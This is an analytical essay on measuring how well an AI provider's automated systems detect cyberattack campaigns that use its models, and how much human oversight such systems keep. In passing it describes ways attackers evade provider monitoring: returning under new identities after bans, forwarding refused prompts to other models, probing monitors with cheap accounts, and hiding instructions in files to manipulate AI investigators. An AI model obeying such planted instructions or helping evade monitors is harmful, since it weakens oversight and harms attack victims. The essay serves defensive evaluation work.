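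Check Point describes another operation that outsiders uncovered through an exposed server. Bissa Scanner, a platform for breaking into websites in bulk, had been running since September 2025 and had more than 900 confirmed victims when researchers published their findings in April 2026. Its operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, fix problems and decide which stolen access was most valuable. The researchers documented no jailbreak. Much of this use of Claude Code would look like ordinary software maintenance, so it may have been harder to detect than the Mexican campaign.

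If we assume, pessimistically, that Anthropic noticed none of these three campaigns before outsiders did, the 95% interval for its recall is 0% to 71%. That would be some evidence against a recall of 80%, but Anthropic could still be catching two thirds of all campaigns.

The three cases are also unrepresentative. A campaign that a provider stops on its first day leaves little to discover, so outsiders will tend to find the ones that providers missed. That makes recall look worse than it is. But outsiders found all three because the attackers left files where strangers could read them, and attackers that careless are probably easier for providers to catch too, which would make recall look better than it is. Check Point says that attackers' mistakes or providers' monitoring revealed every operation in its digest, and that victims' defences revealed none. It adds that operations without such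 mistakes, or ones that run through stolen keys or self-hosted models, remain unclassified. Those would be missing from both lists in a capture-recapture estimate, just like the quiet campaigns in the table.

These cases are more useful for checking a provider's claims than as a measurement. If a company announced 95% recall and outsiders then found three large campaigns it had missed in four months, readers would have good reason to doubt the figure.

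### Searching old records again

A provider can also run a new detector over records an older one has already searched. Suppose the old detector found 40 campaigns in a month of records, and the new one finds 38 of those plus 12 more. The provider now knows of 52 campaigns, so the old detector's recall was at most 40/52, or about 77%.

The same division gives 50 / 52 = 96% for the new system, but this too is only an upper limit. If there were 80 campaigns, the old system would have found 50% and the new one 63%. Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal the problem. Its estimated total, 40 × 50 / 38, or about 53, would be too low because two detectors from the same company tend to miss the same campaigns. The overlap will be especially high if the company trained the new detector on cases that the old one caught.

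The provider could instead have its best investigators examine a random sample of accounts that no monitor flagged. This avoids the monitors' shared blind spots, but attackers are too rare for it to work well. In the earlier example with ten million accounts, the monitor missed five attackers' accounts among the roughly 9.9 million it left unflagged, so investigators would have to examine about two million accounts, on average, to find one attacker. Sampling more heavily from accounts just below the monitor's threshold would find attackers faster, but the provider would learn little about attackers whose accounts looked entirely ordinary.

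Searching again also requires that the records still exist, and the standard retention limit is 30 days. A provider could keep a small encrypted sample for longer, but this would somewhat reduce its customers' privacy.

A second search is useful mainly because it can disprove a claim about recall with little effort. If a new detector finds many campaigns that the old system missed, the old recall figure was too high. If it finds none, either the old system was good or both systems miss the same attackers.

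### The test for red-teaming

Anthropic had a much clearer test for its red-teaming goal, which was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of its bug bounty participants.

Anthropic made the 24 comparisons mentioned earlier by pairing each of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifiers. The automated system won 23 and tied one. The bounties ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

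This is good evidence that the system outperformed the bounty participants on those questions. If the two methods were equally good, the system would have had a 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of winning on all eight questions. The 24 pairs are not 24 independent trials, because each question appears in three of them. The test was also a little narrower than the goal, which covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports results only for biological ones. It judged the outcome itself and says it will publish more details later.

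The result does not transfer to cyber investigations, mainly because the red-teaming test measured something different. It used a fixed list of 24 pairs, whereas nobody has a complete list of real attacks. It also showed only that the software beat people, not what share of all possible jailbreaks either of them found. An automated investigator could similarly beat human analysts by finding 55 of 100 campaigns when they found 50, and still miss nearly half.

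Success at red-teaming could be almost unrelated to success at investigation. A red-teaming system can try thousands of inputs and needs only one to work, whereas an investigator has to find nearly every attacker without accusing thousands of honest customers.

An equally clear test for investigations would need a fixed set of cases. Outside testers could plant 100 campaigns on named product surfaces over three months, half of them designed to be quiet, and keep the list secret until the end. The automated system and a team of human analysts would separately search the same records. The system would pass if it found at least 89 campaigns within a time limit Anthropic had published in advance, found at least as many as the analysts, and stayed below a published limit on wrongly accused customers. This would show whether the system found a large majority of the planted campaigns, but how well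 the result applied to real attackers would depend on how well the testers imitated them.

### How recall changes when attackers adapt

A recall figure describes a system and its opponents at one time. Anthropic similarly says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" for its chemical and biological safeguards, because attackers continually adapt.

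Recall can fall even if no attacker learns anything. Suppose 50 attackers are careless and 50 are careful, and each month a system catches 95% of the careless ones and 40% of the careful ones. Its recall in the first month is 67.5%. If everyone it catches leaves for good and nobody new arrives, on average 2.5 careless and 30 careful attackers remain. The same detector's recall in the second month is then about 44%. The provider is clearly better off despite the lower recall, so it should publish its estimate of the number of attacks along with the share it caught.

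Banned users often come back. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned a reseller platform serving virologists in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and that the operator returned within days under new identities. The platform had also used a zero-retention channel to hide its content and automatically sent any prompt that Claude refused to a competitor's model. None of these methods is specific to biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts, in which a new account replaces each banned one.

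Attackers also adjust to differences in monitoring. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point describes, uses Llama models on another company's servers to write its fraudulent emails. It uses an OpenAI model only for translation, which looks harmless. After a security company exposed the service, its developers added AI features faster than before.

A Russian espionage group had AI rebuild its malware until security products stopped detecting it. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the group's methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. An attacker could try to evade a provider's monitors the same way, using cheap accounts to learn what leads to a ban. This would be slower, because a security product usually reacts at once, while a provider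 can watch quietly and act later. Delaying a ban deprives the attacker of information, but it may also harm current victims.

Providers know about these adaptations because they detected the attackers again. An attacker who adapted successfully would disappear from the records, and the provider could easily mistake that for a successful ban. A single test before January 1, 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence of recall a year later. Testers would need to repeat it every few months, with new methods each time and some knowledge of how the system had caught them before.

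### Weighting attacks by harm

Recall by campaign gives a stolen mailing list the same weight as a national tax database. A provider can weight campaigns by harm instead:

weighted recall = harm from the campaigns it detects / harm from all campaigns

Suppose nine small campaigns have five victims each and one large campaign has 255, for a total of 300. The table compares two detection systems.

| | System A | System B |
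|---|---|---|
| Small campaigns detected | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Large campaign detected | No | Yes |
| Recall by campaign | 90% | 30% |
| Recall by victim | 15% | 88% |

System A detects a large majority of the campaigns, and system B detects the campaigns that account for a large majority of the victims. Most people would prefer system B, unless the small campaigns hit hospitals and the victims of the large ones lost only old passwords.

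Weighting recall by actual harm penalises quick detection. Suppose two attackers each plan to attack 30 organisations. The provider stops one after a single victim and never notices the other, who reaches five. Its recall is 1/6, or 17%, when weighted by actual victims, but 50% when weighted by intended targets. Intended harm is the fairer weight, but the provider has to estimate it, often from an attacker's boasts or an unfinished list of targets.

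The risk score that Guru and colleagues gave to 832 banned accounts partly avoids this, since it covers potential as well as actual consequences. It is also fairly robust to removing technical sophistication, which left the six highest-risk accounts in the same order. But its range is too narrow to measure harm. The worst possible attacker would count for only about twice as much as an average one, although the gap in real damage can be thousands of times larger.

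Real damage is hard to count as well. Gambit's figure of 195 million taxpayer records in the Mexican case is larger than Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living people. One disputed number like that could dominate a year's weighted recall. It makes sense to publish unweighted recall first, then recall for the most serious campaigns as a separate group, with the rule for "most serious" fixed beforehand. That group will usually be small, so its interval will be wide.

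### Who could check the figure

Victims know that someone broke in, but they rarely know whether a model helped. Check Point found that AI-executed commands look much like the work of a skilled person. Security companies sometimes learn which model an attacker used from the attacker's files, but they can't see whether the provider had already flagged the account.

An evaluator inside the company could see both. Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such access, including how to pay the evaluators and protect their independence. The roadmap lists this separately from the investigations goal and doesn't say the evaluators will test the new system. They would be well placed to test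 it, because they could commission the planted campaigns, keep the list of answers, read the system's verdicts and check that nobody had reclassified a miss as unsophisticated.

Governments could contribute a more independent list, since police and intelligence agencies learn about attacks from informants, seized computers and victims who never go public. Goemans and colleagues expect that adequate monitoring for new kinds of AI-enabled attack would involve specialised outside parties, including government authorities, because these parties draw on varied sources. An agency could compare its list with a provider's in private and publish only the three counts that capture-recapture needs. It might leave out its most secret cases, though, which could be the most sophisticated.

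A provider could also make its own record easier to check by publishing each week a cryptographic fingerprint of its confidential list of detected campaigns. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the provider adds random text to the file first, the code reveals nothing useful about the list. When a company like Gambit later announced a campaign, the provider could show an evaluator the dated list and prove whether the campaign was already on it. This would have let Anthropic and OpenAI show what they knew about the Mexican attacks, and when, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

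## What "minimal human involvement" means

A system could detect a large majority of attacks and still need a large staff, so high recall alone would not satisfy the stronger aim. The "minimal or no human involvement" that Anthropic promises could refer to the hours people work or to the decisions they make. If one employee approves every ban, the provider uses little labour, but a person still makes the decisions. Fifty engineers who constantly repair an automated system add up to a lot of labour, even if none of them ever decides a case.

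### Seven decisions

An investigation involves at least seven decisions that a provider could automate separately. It must decide whether to open a case, confirm an attack, suspend an account, name the actor, warn victims, tell the authorities and change the detector. A person can have more or less control over each one:

- A person decides, and nothing happens until they approve it.
- A person can veto, so the software acts after a set delay unless someone stops it.
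- A person audits, checking a sample of the software's decisions afterwards.
- No person is involved.

| Decision | A person decides | A person can veto | A person audits | No person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case | Too slow for 100,000 alerts | Nobody could follow so many proposals | Affordable, and finds some wrong dismissals | Wrong dismissals stay hidden |
| Confirm an attack | Can add evidence, such as a call to a client | Useful if someone reads the case in time | Finds repeated errors, but late | Depends entirely on the software's accuracy |
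| Suspend an account | A fast attacker may finish first | Works only with a delay of minutes | Innocent customers may wait for weeks | Innocent customers have no remedy |
| Name the actor | Slow, but rarely urgent | Reviewers may accept a plausible name | Too late once the name is public | A false accusation could spread |
| Warn victims | Safest for outsiders, but takes hours | Suits routine warnings | Enough for customers with stolen keys | A warning may reach the wrong person |
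| Tell the authorities | Allows judgement about danger and law | Risky if nobody is on duty | Too late if police have already acted | Nobody answers for a false report |
| Change the detector | Slows the response to new methods | Works if software tests the change first | One bad rule may affect thousands | Errors can build on each other |

Suspending an account is usually the most urgent of these decisions and naming the actor is usually the least urgent, because a provider can cut off an attacker without knowing who it is. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage using an operator's language, the group's methods and its choice of targets, and its conclusion matched earlier public reports. An attacker could fake some of these clues, and a company can't easily take back a public accusation against a government.

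Warnings are urgent too, but a warning sent to the wrong place can make things worse. GTG-20006 took mail records from at least eight organisations and secretly linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts. If software had emailed a warning to one of those mailboxes, the attackers might have read it first. Reports to the police carry a similar risk, because software that searched the web for a police contact might find a fake one. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate registered a web address that imitated the French national police. A fixed list of verified contacts would prevent this mistake, but a provider can't keep such a list for every possible victim.

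Changes to the detector get less attention than bans, although they affect every later case. In the earlier example with ten million accounts, a new rule that raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2% would flag another 100,000 harmless customers.

### The argument for automation

The four premises for automating these decisions are each partly true, but none of them supports automating all seven. The premises are that attacks run at machine speed, cases outnumber analysts, AI agents investigate well enough, and people can undo the agents' mistakes.

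Speed is a good reason to automate suspensions, but not decisions that can wait. GTG-1002 could complete a theft within a working day, and some later attackers needed only two or three hours, so an analyst who opens the case the next morning will often be too late. Software could suspend an account for a few hours while a person reads the evidence. Even a short suspension can do harm, though, if the account runs a hospital's booking system.

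The mismatch between cases and analysts is easy to calculate. If the monitor in the earlier example raises about 100,000 alerts and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each:

100,000 × 15 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 14 full-time analysts if the alerts arrive over a year, and 167 if that many arrive every month. Only 95 of the alerts concern attackers, so an analyst would find one attacker's account for every 263 hours of reading, or six to seven weeks of full-time work.

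Real security teams can face even larger numbers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million network alerts from a security operations centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The alerts covered four years, or about 79,000 a day. According to slides by Yang (2024), the researchers also had reports of 227 true attacks there between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. The two periods differ, but alerts far outnumber attacks.

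However, a provider can have a person review every ban without having one review every alert. In the example, the automated investigator confirms about 186 accounts, of which 86 belong to attackers. One person spending two hours on each would finish in 372 hours, or about two and a half months. The number of alerts therefore justifies automating the dismissals, but not the bans. This conclusion depends on the investigator's accuracy. With the error rate of AWS's agent, more than 26,000 accounts would remain, and spending even 15 minutes on each would take over 6,600 hours.

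That agent roughly matched human analysts, but this is not "well enough" at this base rate. Adding a human reviewer who reads the same logs with the same skill would be of limited help. A person adds most when they can get information the software lacks, for example by phoning the client who supposedly ordered a security test.

The weakest premise is that people can undo mistakes. A provider can restore an account in seconds, but it can't give a customer back a lost day of business or retract a name it has given to the police. Wrongly dismissed cases are worse, because nobody knows there is a mistake to undo.

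### Measuring how much people do

Three measures would make a claim of minimal involvement possible to check:

staff minutes per case = all staff time spent on investigations, in minutes / number of cases

share closed unseen = cases that no person opened / all cases

share overturned = automated decisions that reviewers reverse / automated decisions they review

The first measure should include time spent on audits, appeals and repairs to the detector, or a provider could reduce it by moving people to another department. The measure also depends heavily on what counts as a case, because the 372 hours of review come to two hours per confirmed account but 13 seconds per alert. In the same example, the share closed unseen is 99.8%, although a person approves every ban.

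The share overturned is informative only if reviewers check a random sample, and published figures on appeals aren't based on one. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The table adds figures from Anthropic's February 2025 and August 2025 reports. The figures cover bans of every kind, not only those for cyberattacks.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
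|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |

In the most recent period, Anthropic banned an account about every 11 seconds. Reviewing each one by hand for 15 minutes would have taken about 400 full-time staff. Anthropic doesn't give the share that people reviewed, but software presumably made most of these decisions. It therefore seems to be routine already to ban accounts with very little human involvement, and the harder part of the 2027 goal is automating the investigation of campaigns.

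Anthropic overturned 0.12% of the bans, but more may have been mistakes, because about 96% of banned users did not appeal. These included spammers who opened another account and perhaps honest users who gave up. A 1% error rate would mean 14,500 mistaken bans, more than eight times the number Anthropic overturned. The share of appeals doesn't measure the error rate either, since guilty users can appeal too.

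Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* directs banned users to a form, says its Safeguards team can investigate further, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. According to OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a termination, while software tracked repeat violations, sent warnings and could close the account. A person reviewed the appeals, and human raters periodically checked the automated systems. A provider could therefore call the same ban "automated" or "human-reviewed" depending on which step it meant.

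### Whether people are a good check

As Axelsson predicted, people who see many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously, an effect called alarm fatigue. This happened at the American retailer Target in 2013, when attackers stole customers' card details although Target's new security software had detected their malware. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target's team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Many security teams avoid automatic responses for the same reason, which is that they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

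Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 18 agreed that detection and early analysis needed a human in the loop. The researchers recruited this small sample through their own contacts. The survey also predates today's AI agents, so it is better evidence of what analysts experienced than of what software can do now.

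The interviews also showed that most of the supposed false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly reported something with a legitimate explanation. For example, an organisation might knowingly keep an outdated version of Java because an old system needs it. Alarms set off by a professional tester are also benign triggers, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the tester's contract can do little except guess whether the activity was authorised.

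Experienced analysts often reach the right verdict without being able to justify it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. According to the abstract of *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, the employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Twelve people are too few for a precise error rate, but the result suggests that reviewers asked to write down their reasons might explain good decisions poorly, which would be a problem when a banned customer appeals.

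AI-written reports create a different risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A review tool that lets staff approve a ban with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it would encourage approvals. The Safety Report also notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so better design could reduce it.

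Security analysts seem willing to reuse text written by an AI system. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built during more than a year of fieldwork in a security operations centre. Analysts used it in the last four months and reused its output in over 90% of the closing reports where they had consulted it. They became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they adapted it to their needs. The high rate of reuse may mean that the output was good, that the analysts had stopped checking it, or some of both. A provider would most need experimental evidence on whether reviewers notice errors in AI-written case reports, and there seems to be little of it.

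A reviewer adds safety only by rejecting wrong reports at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a careful reviewer of the 186 confirmed accounts rejects 80% of the false confirmations and 5% of the true ones, while a hurried reviewer rejects 5% of both.

| Reviewer | Attackers banned | Harmless customers banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Careful | 82 | 20 | 80% |
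| Hurried | 82 | 95 | 46% |

The hurried reviewer leaves precision unchanged, lets four attackers go and delays every ban. They may also do harm by making others think that somebody has checked the cases. A provider could find out which kind of reviewer it has by adding reports with known errors to the queue. If reviewers approve nearly all of these, the provider should give them more time and fewer cases, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

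### Legal limits in the European Union

European law restricts some fully automated decisions but doesn't generally require a person to approve each ban. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

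The GDPR covers any provider that handles personal data while offering services to people in the EU, including through chat sites, coding tools and APIs. But Article 22 protects individuals, so suspending a company's account may fall outside it. Whether a suspension counts as "significant" is also debatable. Losing a chatbot for a few hours probably doesn't, but a freelance programmer who loses the tool they work with has a much stronger case, as does someone automatically reported to the police.

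A token human reviewer may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, a provider whose staff approve nearly every AI-written report might still be making automated decisions under the law.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services in the EU, has a more specific rule for complaints. Online platforms must let users complain about certain decisions, including account suspensions for illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. The platform can suspend an account automatically, but Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means.

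Article 20 covers online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. It is unclear how much of a model provider's business counts as a platform. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027. That is a different category from a platform, so the designation alone doesn't extend Article 20 to ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function. But Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties of both platforms and search engines.

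The companies' reports suggest that the rule misses the products that matter most for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Its list of services includes ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video tool Sora, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai, the company's chat site, fall under the act. An attacker or an innocent tester who uses Claude Code or an API key would probably have to rely on the GDPR and the provider's own appeals process. A provider that wanted one procedure for all its customers could have a person decide every appeal. If users appealed at Anthropic's recent rate, about 3.6% of bans, the roughly 186 suspensions in the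 worked example would lead to only six or seven appeals.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI has published more about referrals for violence than for cyberattacks, and one case shows that human review can fail too. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that an automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

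OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account. The reviewers apparently applied the old threshold, so software using the same threshold would have made the same decision. OpenAI learned that the suspect had a second account only after her name became public. Its system for finding banned users who returned had missed that account, and more careful review of the first one would not have found it.

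OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and that the company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This test fits a planned shooting better than a stolen database. OpenAI's policy on government requests is also narrow, allowing it to hand over user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). An attack on a hospital might qualify as an emergency, but most data thefts would not. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its recent cases with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves a good deal to judgement.

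Providers can file many reports when the law and the evidence are clear. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Software can match much of that material against fingerprints of known images. There are no such fingerprints for an intention to break into a company, so it makes sense for a person to decide which cyber cases to refer, particularly as there should be few of them.

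### When the monitor itself fails

Automation also adds a component that can fail. Anthropic says its detection systems run on Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained as classifiers. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches may make the same mistakes. If Claude accepts a cover story that an attack is a legitimate test, the monitor may accept it too, and then the investigator.

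Shared errors can make a second check much less effective. Suppose an investigator wrongly confirms 100 accounts, and a second model catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. Ten wrong confirmations remain if it shares none of the errors, but 55 remain if it shares half, because it misses all 50 shared errors and five of the others. Using a different company's model for the second check might help, although models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes. The customers' records would also have to go to another company, or the check would have to run on a separate copy of its model.

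Attackers can hide instructions in their files, and these become more dangerous once software can suspend accounts by itself. Attackers might use them to get their own case dismissed, or to get someone else flagged, such as a rival or the security team pursuing them. A provider can limit the damage by separating reading from acting. One model reads the records and can return only fixed fields, such as an account number and a category of evidence. A simple program that never reads the text then checks that the cited records exist and enforces limits, such as a maximum number of suspensions per hour.

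A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a software update cuts off the logs from one product surface, alarms there fall to zero, which looks the same as a quiet week. Sending a few harmless test cases through every surface each day would reveal this quickly and take very little staff time.

### A division of labour

A provider could reasonably call human involvement minimal if software did nearly all the reading and people made the few decisions that are hard to reverse. The table applies this standard to the 100,000 alerts in the worked example, with assumed hours for the smaller tasks.

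| Task | Who does it | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and dismissing cases | Software; people audit 1,000 dismissals at 15 minutes each | 250 |
| Suspending an account during a live attack | Software, for at most 24 hours unless a person confirms it | 0 |
| Confirming attacks and banning permanently | A person, with two hours for each of 186 accounts | 372 |
| Warning customers whose keys were stolen | Software, through contacts it already has | 0 |
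| Warning other victims, naming actors, telling the authorities, deciding appeals | A person | 200 |
| Changing the detector | Software proposes and tests; a person approves | 100 |
| Total | | 922 |

This is about half of one full-time job, and less than 4% of the 25,000 hours that reading every alert would take. If 100,000 alerts arrived every month, the work would need about six people, plus cover for nights and weekends. The temporary suspensions would still hurt some innocent customers for up to a day, so the software should use them only when it finds evidence of an attack in progress.

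The strongest objection is that people would control very little under this arrangement. They would see almost only the cases the software selected, in reports it wrote, and automation bias could make their approval a formality. Nearly 99% of cases would close without anyone seeing them. In the example, the automated investigator wrongly dismisses nine attackers' accounts among about 99,900 dismissals, so an audit of 1,000 dismissals has only about a 9% chance of including any of them.

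An audit that usually finds nothing is also easy to cancel. Anthropic had a process that checked a sample of Claude's training data against the company's principles. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and one later run flagged nothing. That may have been sensible for training data, but an audit for rare attackers cancelled for the same reason would end long before it had a fair chance of finding one. Planted attacks would test the dismissals much more efficiently, though only for methods that the testers can imitate. People would still decide whom to ban, but in practice the software would determine whether anyone reviewed the most unusual attackers.
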